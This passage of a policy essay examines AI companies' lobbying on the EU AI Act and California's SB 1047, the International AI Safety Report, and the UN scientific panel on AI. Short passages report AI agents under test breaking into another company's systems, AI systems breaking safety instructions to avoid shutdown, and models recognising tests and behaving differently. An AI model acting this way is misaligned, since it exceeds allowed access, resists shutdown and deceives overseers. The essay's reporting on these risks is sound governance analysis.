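The companies gave public-spirited reasons for these plans. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted policymakers to have impartial information. Lue said policymakers were asking for an independent scientific view because future risks were so uncertain. Microsoft also openly cited commercial benefits, arguing that interoperable rules would let companies spend money on safety instead of overlapping legal requirements and would help small firms sell abroad.

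Their lobbying is one way to check these reasons, because legislators were debating two major bills in the same period. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. Legislators then had to decide whether a general-purpose model should count as high-risk in itself or only when someone used it for a high-risk purpose.

*Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes a paper that Google sent to EU commissioners' offices in 2022, arguing that general-purpose systems were "purpose neutral" and so not high-risk. Microsoft co-signed an industry letter that year saying that the AI Act needed no special section on such systems. OpenAI made a similar case in a seven-page paper in September 2022, according to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). In June 2023 the European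 Parliament approved a text without the wording that OpenAI had opposed. It included a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", which developers train on large amounts of data and can adapt to many uses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent the previous month touring world capitals and calling for global regulation of AI.

The companies kept lobbying during the final negotiations. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, quotes papers they sent to member governments. Google wrote in September that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when companies used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft asked legislators to exempt models that were not on the market and to "remove references to independent experts". Hassabis called for greater regulation the month after Google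 sent its paper.

Smaller companies may have had more influence on the outcome. On 10 November 2023 the talks stalled because France, Germany and Italy rejected tighter rules for foundation models. Verfassungsblog (2023) attributes their stance to pressure from European developers such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, and Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) also thinks these two had the decisive influence. The deal negotiators reached in December kept binding duties for developers of general-purpose models but left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes as a severe weakening.

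California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that big technology companies vocally opposed it and that Meta, Microsoft and Google had sent lawmakers long letters. OpenAI also opposed the bill.

Anthropic (2024), by contrast, told a committee chair in July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. They adopted many of the changes it proposed and rejected many others. On 21 August, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

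### Do commercial interests explain the support?

If the companies supported a panel mainly because they thought governments knew too little, they should also have welcomed rules that gave governments more information. Microsoft's 2024 plan for compulsory notification fits this explanation, but its earlier attempt to remove independent experts from the AI Act does not. At least four commercial motives could also explain the companies' support, and each would lead them to behave differently.

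A company that wants fewer divergent rules should accept a strict rule if it applies widely, and should object most to laws that cover one state or country. Microsoft's behaviour in 2024 fits this well. It opposed a Californian bill while proposing an international licensing system that would have covered its own cloud business. But Google, Microsoft and OpenAI tried to narrow the AI Act, even though it would give 27 countries one set of rules. They clearly cared about what the rules required as well as how uniform they were.

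*SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a useful test of this motive by challenging OpenAI to say whether it would support a federal law otherwise identical to SB 1047. If OpenAI's real objection was to separate state rules, it should have been able to say yes.

Companies may also have supported a panel because it would cost them little. That reason would lead them to praise an advisory panel and then resist outside scrutiny that was expensive or compulsory. Their lobbying on the AI Act mostly fits this pattern. Besides objecting to independent experts, Microsoft called a duty to disclose copyrighted training material "disproportionate and burdensome", and Google called it unnecessary. Both also objected to reporting their models' environmental impact. However, low cost explains why a company would not mind a panel, but not why its chief executive would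 help to design one. Nor does it explain why Microsoft proposed licensing, which would be expensive, although large cloud companies could afford it more easily than small competitors.

Companies might also have hoped to influence the definitions that later rules would use. If so, they would have tried to supply the tests and move the boundaries of legal categories. They certainly tried to move the boundaries in Brussels. OpenAI supported making foundation models a separate category, and Google wanted to confine the rules to the most capable ones. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that showed the three EU institutions' positions side by side, with its own preferred wording in a fourth column. Companies also had far better access to officials than their critics did. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 84 with industry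 and trade associations and twelve with civil society.

There is less evidence that companies supported a panel to gain influence. Lue did want the Frontier Model Forum, which Google had launched with other leading developers, to work with governments on testing. The panel that Suleyman and colleagues proposed would also have drawn on experts from companies. But they reserved no seats for industry and insisted that the panel be independent of commercial bias. A company that mainly wanted influence would probably have asked for a larger role.

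The last motive is delay. Critics of industry might suspect it first, because the Global Climate Coalition had supported climate research while opposing limits on emissions. If companies wanted delay, they would use gaps in the science as a reason to postpone laws. Suleyman and Schmidt seem to do this in one passage, where they want to educate lawmakers "before we charge head first into over-regulating". Anthropic, by contrast, cautiously supported SB 1047 without waiting for a full international assessment. In the papers that Perrigo and Corporate Europe Observatory quote, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI mostly argued that the duties were too heavy or belonged with the businesses that used their models, and they did not ask legislators to wait for a scientific panel.

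The wish for uniform rules and the small burden of a panel therefore explain Google's and Microsoft's behaviour better than a plan to delay legislation does. Neither explanation fits Anthropic's position on SB 1047 very well. Opinion inside the companies also varied. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had publicly backed the bill, although three of those four employers opposed it. A chief executive's call for a panel may therefore be a poor guide to what the company's lobbyists will do or what its researchers want.

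### Who did not sign, and what governments did

Seven people wrote the Carnegie summary, of whom only Suleyman and Amodei headed AI laboratories. Hassabis and Microsoft supported the idea separately, and Suleyman had joined Microsoft by the time it published its scheme. Nobody from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or a Chinese developer signed the summary, but they may not have been asked. OpenAI's founders had also already called for a stronger body with powers of inspection.

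Governments took up the general idea, but never created a panel under the name Suleyman and Schmidt had suggested. At the end of the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that like-minded governments had agreed on an advisory panel modelled on the IPCC. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute criticised the announcement in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. The panel's first task was the report that became the International AI Safety Report.

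It is hard to tell how much the company leaders contributed to that decision. The Carnegie summary came out only five days before the summit opened, by which time British officials had presumably done most of their preparation. Other people had also already proposed similar bodies. By 2026 some of the same leaders were proposing a US-led body that would set standards as well as advise.

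## The International AI Safety Report

The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the report that came out of the Bletchley summit. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and a full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), in January 2025. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026.

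Bengio's team relies on existing research, whereas Suleyman and Schmidt had also hoped that companies would confide in their panel.

### How the report is made

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Bengio chose the writers and had the final say on the scope and wording. Each country at the summit could nominate an expert to an advisory panel, which commented on drafts. If the nominees could not agree, Bengio decided, and anyone who still objected could ask for a footnote or appendix recording the disagreement.

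The UK government said that the IPCC's practice helped inspire these rules, but the rules give governments much less control than the IPCC's do. No government can block a sentence, as it could in an IPCC summary, and none has committed itself to the text. According to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of the governments that supported it.

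More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Bengio, the independent researcher Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria led the work. Outside specialists read early drafts. The full draft then went to the government nominees, to senior advisers including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". IPCC authors, by contrast, must give a written answer to each comment on their first two drafts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has 220 pages and 1,451 references.

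A secretariat at the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, runs the process. The UK government has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find it a long-term international home. The report therefore still depends heavily on one government, although its writers have full control of the content.

The rules also forbid policy recommendations, so the report describes possible measures and attributes opinions about them to others. On audits, for example, it notes that some researchers favour outside auditing and standardisation because voluntary self-governance has weaknesses, but it does not say whether governments should require either. Supporters and opponents of an early law can both quote its description of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work and governments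 that wait may leave society exposed to serious harm.

### The companies' part

Eighteen organisations reviewed the 2026 edition on behalf of industry. They included Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, IBM, LG AI Research, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. The list contains no major Chinese developer. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are also missing, though the report's team may not have asked them.

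None of the writers listed a frontier developer as their affiliation. Companies could comment on the text but had no authority over it. One of the government nominees, Japan's Hiroaki Kitano, was a senior executive at Sony.

A company that reviews a draft does not have to endorse the findings, hand over data or change how it tests its models. It can point out errors and argue for different wording, but it can no longer say that the writers never consulted it. The acknowledgements name the reviewers but do not include their comments, so they do not show whether, for example, Meta asked for changes to the section on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

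Microsoft's part in the review is consistent with its earlier lobbying to leave independent experts out of the AI Act. Independent experts also wrote the report it reviewed, but that report could not directly affect Microsoft's products.

The second edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable models and, unlike the first, leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Google and Microsoft had objected to proposed EU duties on copyright and environmental reporting, so the narrower scope removed subjects on which they disagreed with regulators, but there is no evidence that they asked for the change. Bengio attributes it to extensive consultation and a wish to complement the UN panel's work.

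### Findings that rules could use

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. In these frameworks, a developer states which severe risks it tests for and how it will respond to particular test results. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. With a dozen examples available, legislators could easily require every frontier developer to publish one.

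It would be much harder to require the same safeguards at the same level of risk. The 2026 edition compares the twelve frameworks, and companies use even the same word differently:

| Company | Label | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Require security controls and safeguards |
| Meta | High | Not release the model |
| Microsoft | High or critical | Carry out further review and add mitigations |

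Nvidia scores its models from one to five instead, and xAI sets thresholds using public benchmark scores. The frameworks also differ in how often they require testing and whether their strongest response is to pause development or delete the model. They typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits that regulators use in aviation and nuclear power. A standards committee would have to reconcile these differences before a regulator could compare one company's "high" rating with another's.

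No one routinely checks whether companies follow their frameworks. Standardised external audits do not exist, and the International AI Safety Report found no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some much better than others. The lack of routine checks is probably the report's most useful finding for a legislator, because a company cannot fill this gap by publishing another document.

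Another finding is that benchmarks can miss unreliable behavior. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. They could have met a standard that required only a minimum benchmark score. A good standard would also require evidence from real use, which is slower to collect and often belongs to the developer.

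Rules can also become outdated quickly. By early 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Much of the recent progress came from work done after a model's main training run, or from giving the model more computing power while it answers. A law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute may therefore miss some of the models legislators most want to regulate.

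### Evidence from the developers

The UK government's rules require the writers to be open about their sources and contributors' interests. In the reference list, an asterisk marks work that an AI company published or that has mostly company-affiliated authors. Of the first 100 references in the 2026 edition, 45 have an asterisk. The share across the whole list is probably lower, because the first 100 include many descriptions of AI models by their own developers, cited in a table of AI systems.

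However, some company research has no asterisk. Google researchers wrote most of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, and OpenAI staff wrote most of an influential 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. Both papers appeared in the proceedings of an academic conference, so the team may be marking only company documents and papers that have not been peer reviewed.

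Company evidence matters most on questions that outsiders cannot investigate. Only a developer can see everything that its users ask its models to do, whereas climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide without asking an oil company. Much of the evidence that state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from security analyses by AI companies. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The comparison of safety frameworks also relies on the companies' own documents to establish what each company promises.

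The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) openly describes this problem, which its writers have no power to solve. It lists "information asymmetries" among the main obstacles to managing AI's risks. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, but they do not disclose much of this. They also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Outsiders cannot afford to repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

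A frontier developer can therefore influence the report by choosing what to publish. A company that publishes a worrying test result gives the writers evidence to cite, while one that keeps such results private may look safer than it is. Laws that require disclosure would help correct this, so scientific assessment may depend on regulation as well as inform it.

### The United States withdraws its support

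The US Department of Commerce backed the first edition. In July 2025 the UK government still listed Abby Warren, a lawyer at the department, as the American nominee to the advisory panel. Bengio (2025) counted representatives from 30 countries in the November 2025 update. The panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had nominees from 29 countries, not including the United States.

Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final version. The Commerce Department has not explained why. The United States had left the World Health Organization and announced its withdrawal from the IPCC weeks earlier, so a general retreat from international bodies seems a more likely explanation than an objection to a particular finding.

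The decision had little effect on how the team produced the report. Researchers at American universities still helped write it, American companies still reviewed it, and its rules did not require any government's consent. But Bengio said that wider international agreement was better.

The loss may be larger after publication, because panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries and no American official now has that task. Developers in the United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024, and those in China, which kept its nominee, produced 24.2%, by a count that uses the research group Epoch AI's definition of "notable". The government with the most direct authority over frontier developers is therefore no longer formally involved, although five of the largest AI companies are.

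### Updates between editions

Bengio's team published the report's two full editions about a year apart, far faster than the IPCC completes its assessments. The team still found this too slow because, as it explained in the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report: First Key Update* (2025), significant changes could happen within months, and sometimes weeks.

That first update, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for several of the most serious risks. It discussed training methods that let models reason step by step. A second update, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management, the areas closest to standard-setting. Both were much shorter than a full edition.

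The February 2026 edition, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, shows how quickly an assessment can become outdated. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Both companies had reviewed the report. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, found in September that the incident combined three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

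The two judgements do not strictly contradict each other, because people stopped the agents. But a regulator who had used the February edition to decide how urgently to act would have had reason to reconsider within months. Frequent updates help, but they also give a standards committee less time to turn one set of findings into a specification before the next arrives.

### Use in standards and laws

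There is little evidence that the report has shaped particular rules, though governments do circulate it. The Australian industry department, for example, has posted the 2026 edition on its website, along with the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). This makes the findings easier for officials to use.

The report's findings can reach regulators more directly through its advisory panel. The European Union's nominee in July 2025 was Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the European AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Singapore chose Denise Wong, a senior official at the agency that regulates its information and media industries. These officials can bring a finding to their own institutions without citing the report, so counting citations would underestimate its influence. However, they would have known about much of the underlying research without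 the report.

The timing of AI laws and codes limits how much credit the report can be given for them. The AI Act took effect in 2024, before the first full edition. The EU's code of practice and California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, came later in 2025, and both deal with how developers manage and disclose severe risks. But several companies had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023, and 16 developers promised to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the same month the interim report came out. Legislators could have taken the idea directly from the companies. The 2026 edition describes the code and the law as new developments and considers it too early to judge their effects in detail.

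More recently, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) on 9 November. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards, and agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. These commitments address several gaps that Bengio's team had identified. Six of the companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, had reviewed the report's 2026 edition, and five of the governments had nominees on its panel.

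The declaration's list of earlier efforts that prepared the way for it does not include the report, possibly because the list consists mainly of political commitments and meetings. But it does include the Seoul commitments, in which the companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks.

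## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that promised a scientific panel to assess AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss the panel's findings. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue through resolution 79/325, which it approved without a vote.

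The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 panel members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add briefs on particular themes. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel's reports review existing research, but the panel's remit covers the benefits of AI as well as its risks. The remit excludes military uses, which is a sizeable gap because the same model can find software flaws for a company's security staff and for an army.

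### The appointments and the American vote

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. In his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, António Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. After the review, he recommended 40 candidates from 37 countries to the General Assembly. No country may have more than two members, and only China, Germany and the United States have two.

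The Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

The American representative had asked for a recorded vote to register her government's "strong objection". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), she called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. AP (2026) quoted her as saying that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might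 influence. She also complained of the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members.

Six months earlier, in August, the United States had let the resolution through. At the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, so it was willing to stand alone. The choice of members may have hardened its position, since it objected to the panel "as currently constituted". But its complaint about the UN's mandate applied just as much in August.

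The resolution gives neither body any power to make rules, which contradicts the charge of regulation. The worry about governments' influence is better founded, because governments could nominate candidates and the Secretary-General had to give those nominations due consideration. Ukraine abstained over one of these nominees, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. Still, China has no more seats than the United States, and no single member can block a finding.

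### Faster than the IPCC and further from governments

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. It published its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. The first full report is due in 2027, with others to follow every year, whereas an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years.

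In June, Bengio described the drafting in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members split into seven working groups, on subjects ranging from the science of AI to child safety, and could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. The full panel also met weekly. At a retreat in Madrid in April, the members formed a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text.

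This schedule left little time for the kind of outside criticism that IPCC authors must answer in writing. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts and other interested people. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations over the panel, notes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Governments that want quick answers may therefore rely most on the less thoroughly checked briefs.

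Neither governments nor the UN approve the panel's findings. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a channel for governments to guide the panel, and more say over nominations. Richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel and largely got their way, so no government has committed itself to the findings as it would to an IPCC summary.

The IPCC's member governments also decide its rules of procedure. Resolution 79/325 does not say who should write the UN panel's rules. According to Oweke, this is because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The panel's members have had to devise their own rules. In Madrid they considered what would happen if one member's strong objection to a conclusion stalled the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished draft and either sign off or have a disagreement stated at the end. No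 member had a disagreement stated in the preliminary report.

In February, the British representative urged the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. In June, the United Kingdom was still asking whether the panel would publish its methodology. It also asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads as well.

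The pressure towards caution remained even though governments did not take part in the drafting. Ressa said that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also described it as the minimum on which all the members agreed. The report's disclaimer describes only a "broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers therefore cannot tell whether all 40 members supported a particular sentence or only most of them.

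### What the preliminary report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that capabilities were improving faster than methods of managing risk, and warned that the gap might lead to catastrophic outcomes. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests and could behave differently during them, so any standard based on test results would have to account for this.

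Some leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds. When Ressa presented the report to journalists, she said that no standardised evaluation or outside check supported these thresholds. She concluded that restraint on the most powerful systems "depends on developer goodwill", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. Bengio's team had reached much the same view five months earlier in the International AI Safety Report. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be, because Bengio led both groups and both relied on much of the same research.

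The panel's findings on concentration have no real counterpart in that report. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15% and the rest of the world has 10%. Ressa added that companies had produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. By her figures, American institutions produced 59 of that year's notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

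AI concentration affects whether countries' laws can be compatible, as well as who profits. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. They could require a safety test by law, but would have to rely on a foreign institute or the developer to run it. The report warns that countries dependent on foreign models may end up "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit", a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*.

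The panel counted dozens of governance instruments meant to build ethics and human rights into AI. It found them fragmented and concentrated among a few corporations. Their sponsors rarely measure whether they work, and the institutions that could assess them independently are still "embryonic". A legislator who wanted to copy the most effective existing rule would therefore have little evidence for choosing one.

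Five researchers at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab objected to this part of the report in a paper titled *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the panel should have built on rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on generative AI. They fear that dismissing existing rules as unfit for frontier models will push governments towards improvised measures, and they cite the American order that made Anthropic disable two models in June. The order is an example of improvised regulation, but it came before the report, so the panel cannot have encouraged it.

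### Why the panel makes no recommendations

Journalists at the July briefing repeatedly asked why the panel had not proposed anything. One asked why it had not called for an international body to examine new models before release, given that the United States had just restored access to Anthropic's models. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role, and that doing so would politicise its work and make it harder for members to present the evidence.

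Bengio based this on a distinction between truth and preferences. Scientists can establish what an AI system does, but people in different countries want different things from it. He thought that the truth "gets distorted" when the two mix. He cited the disputes over IPCC summaries as an example, and said that people who had seen such disputes had advised keeping the two completely separate. Ressa added the practical reason that a report without prescriptions can be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

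A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the IPCC had spent years explaining the science of climate change and "it didn't work". Bengio answered that the Dialogue existed to deal with policy and that scientists could still campaign outside the panel, as he and Ressa do. This division of labour is reasonable as long as the Dialogue can do its part.

Governments disagree about how strictly the panel should keep to its role. In June, India insisted that the panel keep to its agreed mandate and warned against prescribing policy. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, and China jointly asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". China said separately that it hoped the recommendations would be practical. Many of these requests concerned access to technology and help building expertise, the subject governments had ranked first in the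 consultations before the Dialogue.

In practice, it is also hard for the panel to avoid making recommendations. Ressa told journalists that the report was "very firm" that regulators should target the design of manipulative systems instead of individual pieces of content. Tech Policy Press describes a Global AI Fund, which the UN would help to organise, as the panel's "proposed response" to concentration. Both sound much like recommendations. A government that dislikes them could accuse the panel of exceeding its mandate, even if it accepted the evidence behind them.

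### What industry asked for

Trade associations tried to influence the panel before governments had agreed on its design. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), which represents technology and telecommunications companies, spoke at a UN consultation in February 2025. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) later commented line by line on the first draft of the resolution. That draft proposed a committee of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and an advisory committee of 40 members elected by the General Assembly.

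| What the associations wanted | What resolution 79/325 provides |
|---|---|
| A panel that reviews existing research and does none of its own (CCIA and ICC) | The panel synthesises and analyses existing research |
| Members from the private sector (CCIA and ICC) | An open call, with no seats reserved for industry |
| A small expert group, such as the draft's committee of 20 (ICC) | One panel of 40 |
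| Disclosure of candidates' interests (ICC) | Disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term |
| A Dialogue without prescriptive recommendations (CCIA) or binding outcomes (ICC) | Discussions and a summary by the co-chairs |
| Attention to intellectual property (ICC) | No mention |

The associations got most of what they wanted, but this does not show that they caused it. The draft already described the Dialogue as a place for discussion, and many governments had their own reasons for wanting a panel without regulatory powers. The associations also represent many kinds of business, so their submissions are only a rough guide to what frontier developers wanted.

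The associations' requests fit the earlier pattern in which companies welcomed advice and resisted obligations. The ICC argued that if the Dialogue's outcomes were non-binding, participants could exchange good practice without being drawn into negotiations over wording. CCIA asked that neither body duplicate the work of technical standards organisations such as ISO. In effect, the associations supported assessing evidence at the UN but wanted standards to stay with the organisations where companies' engineers already help write them.

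Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a UN session in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, eight days after the appointments, that people often disagree about a solution because they "don't have a common understanding of the problem". He therefore called a shared scientific account of AI an "indispensable tool", which governments could connect with the Dialogue to develop policy. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), he promised Microsoft's "full energy and resources" to help but did not mention money, data or access to models.

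Smith's argument explains some disputes better than others. Two governments that disagree about whether a model can help make a pathogen might settle it with a good test. But agreement on the science would not have settled the American dispute over the Kyoto Protocol, which was also about cost and fairness.

Smith also wanted the panel to concentrate on the present. He had asked Microsoft's Copilot to grade past predictions by well-known people in technology, and the average mark was 25%. But Bengio told governments in June that their biggest blind spot was the range of plausible futures, and that they should prepare for all of them. Suleyman and Schmidt had also asked for forecasts in their 2023 proposal. A panel that followed Smith's advice would make fewer embarrassing mistakes, but it would give standards committees less warning of what their tests would need to measure.

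Guterres went further than Smith at the same session. He said that when countries agree on how to test systems and measure risk, "we create interoperability", and a start-up in New Delhi could then sell its product globally with confidence. This is the UN's clearest statement of how science might lead to compatible rules. This outcome depends on somebody writing the common tests, and resolution 79/325 does not give that task to the panel or the Dialogue.

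### Company employees on the panel

Four of the 40 members work for large American technology companies, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, and Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind. Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta. Silvio Savarese is the chief scientist of Salesforce, which sells business software. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

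This gives companies a more direct role than they had in the International AI Safety Report, where they could only comment on drafts. On the UN panel, their employees help write and approve the text, as the other members do. But they serve in a personal capacity, and governments may have wanted them there. France, for example, nominated Barral.

The best argument for including them is that much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside companies. The ICC pointed out that many breakthroughs come from the private sector. A developer's employee may know that a published benchmark is misleading, or that a proposed safeguard has already failed. But employees usually cannot reveal their employer's secrets, so they would help the panel more with interpreting public evidence than with obtaining new evidence.

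The panel could have drawn on this knowledge in other ways. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), another comment on the first draft, recommended an industry advisory council that included both small firms and large developers, and a separate council for civil society. It also recommended letting up to three experts with industry ties join each working group. An advisory council would have made it clearer when a company was speaking for itself, whereas the public cannot tell what any member contributed to the panel's text.

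Four of the 40 members cannot force a finding through or veto one, but they could have more influence in the working groups, which would have only about six members each if the panel divided evenly. Oweke doubts that the panel can be fully protected from the industry, and notes that critics have accused some of these members' employers of suppressing unfavourable research.

In June the European Union asked the co-chairs how the panel managed conflicts of interest, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It said that those organisations should have no access to the panel's deliberations. Pakistan also asked for safeguards because technology companies play a large role in AI research. Ressa replied that members had to keep their disclosures up to date, that confidentiality arrangements were in place, and that the panel strictly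 limited access to its meetings and documents.

### Donors, disclosure and the secretariat

These safeguards mostly operate out of public view. Tucker and colleagues complain that the preliminary report contains no declarations of members' interests. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose their interests but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC, the usual model for the panel, keeps individual disclosures confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The critics are therefore asking the panel to be more open about members' interests than the IPCC is.

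Tucker and colleagues have a similar complaint about the panel's funding. The resolution called for the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, which it said should be public. The report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. It does not give the amounts or say whether the donors attached conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture, but they think donors could influence the panel without anyone outside noticing.

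They also criticise the panel's report because its claims about capabilities rely heavily on results from developers and organisations close to them, even though the report warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The panel could at least have marked which results came from companies, as the International AI Safety Report tries to do.

Several of the critics' questions already had partial answers. The critics wrote that it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings, but the United Nations' *FAQ* rules out UN review or approval. They also asked how the members settled disagreements. Bengio had explained this orally to the Assembly in June, but the procedure was not published, so a future panel could change it without telling anyone.

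The dispute sharpened in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British outlet Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN's general position is that disclosure and service in a personal capacity keep the panel's advice impartial. The acknowledgement makes it harder to rely on disclosure alone, but it does not show that anyone changed a finding to please a donor, and the warnings in the panel's report about unverified safeguards and concentrated power are unflattering to both companies. Tucker and colleagues propose a standing committee with rules on when members must stand aside, which would let the panel answer reports of conflicts with a record of how it had handled them.

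Accounts differ on who runs the panel's secretariat. Oweke writes that governments wanted to draw on a wider group of agencies rather than give the job to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Tucker and colleagues write that the secretariat sits within that office. The resolution supports Oweke's account of what governments intended, since it mentions an inter-agency working group but not the office. In practice, the office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate a secretariat that also includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO, according to the United Nations' FAQ.

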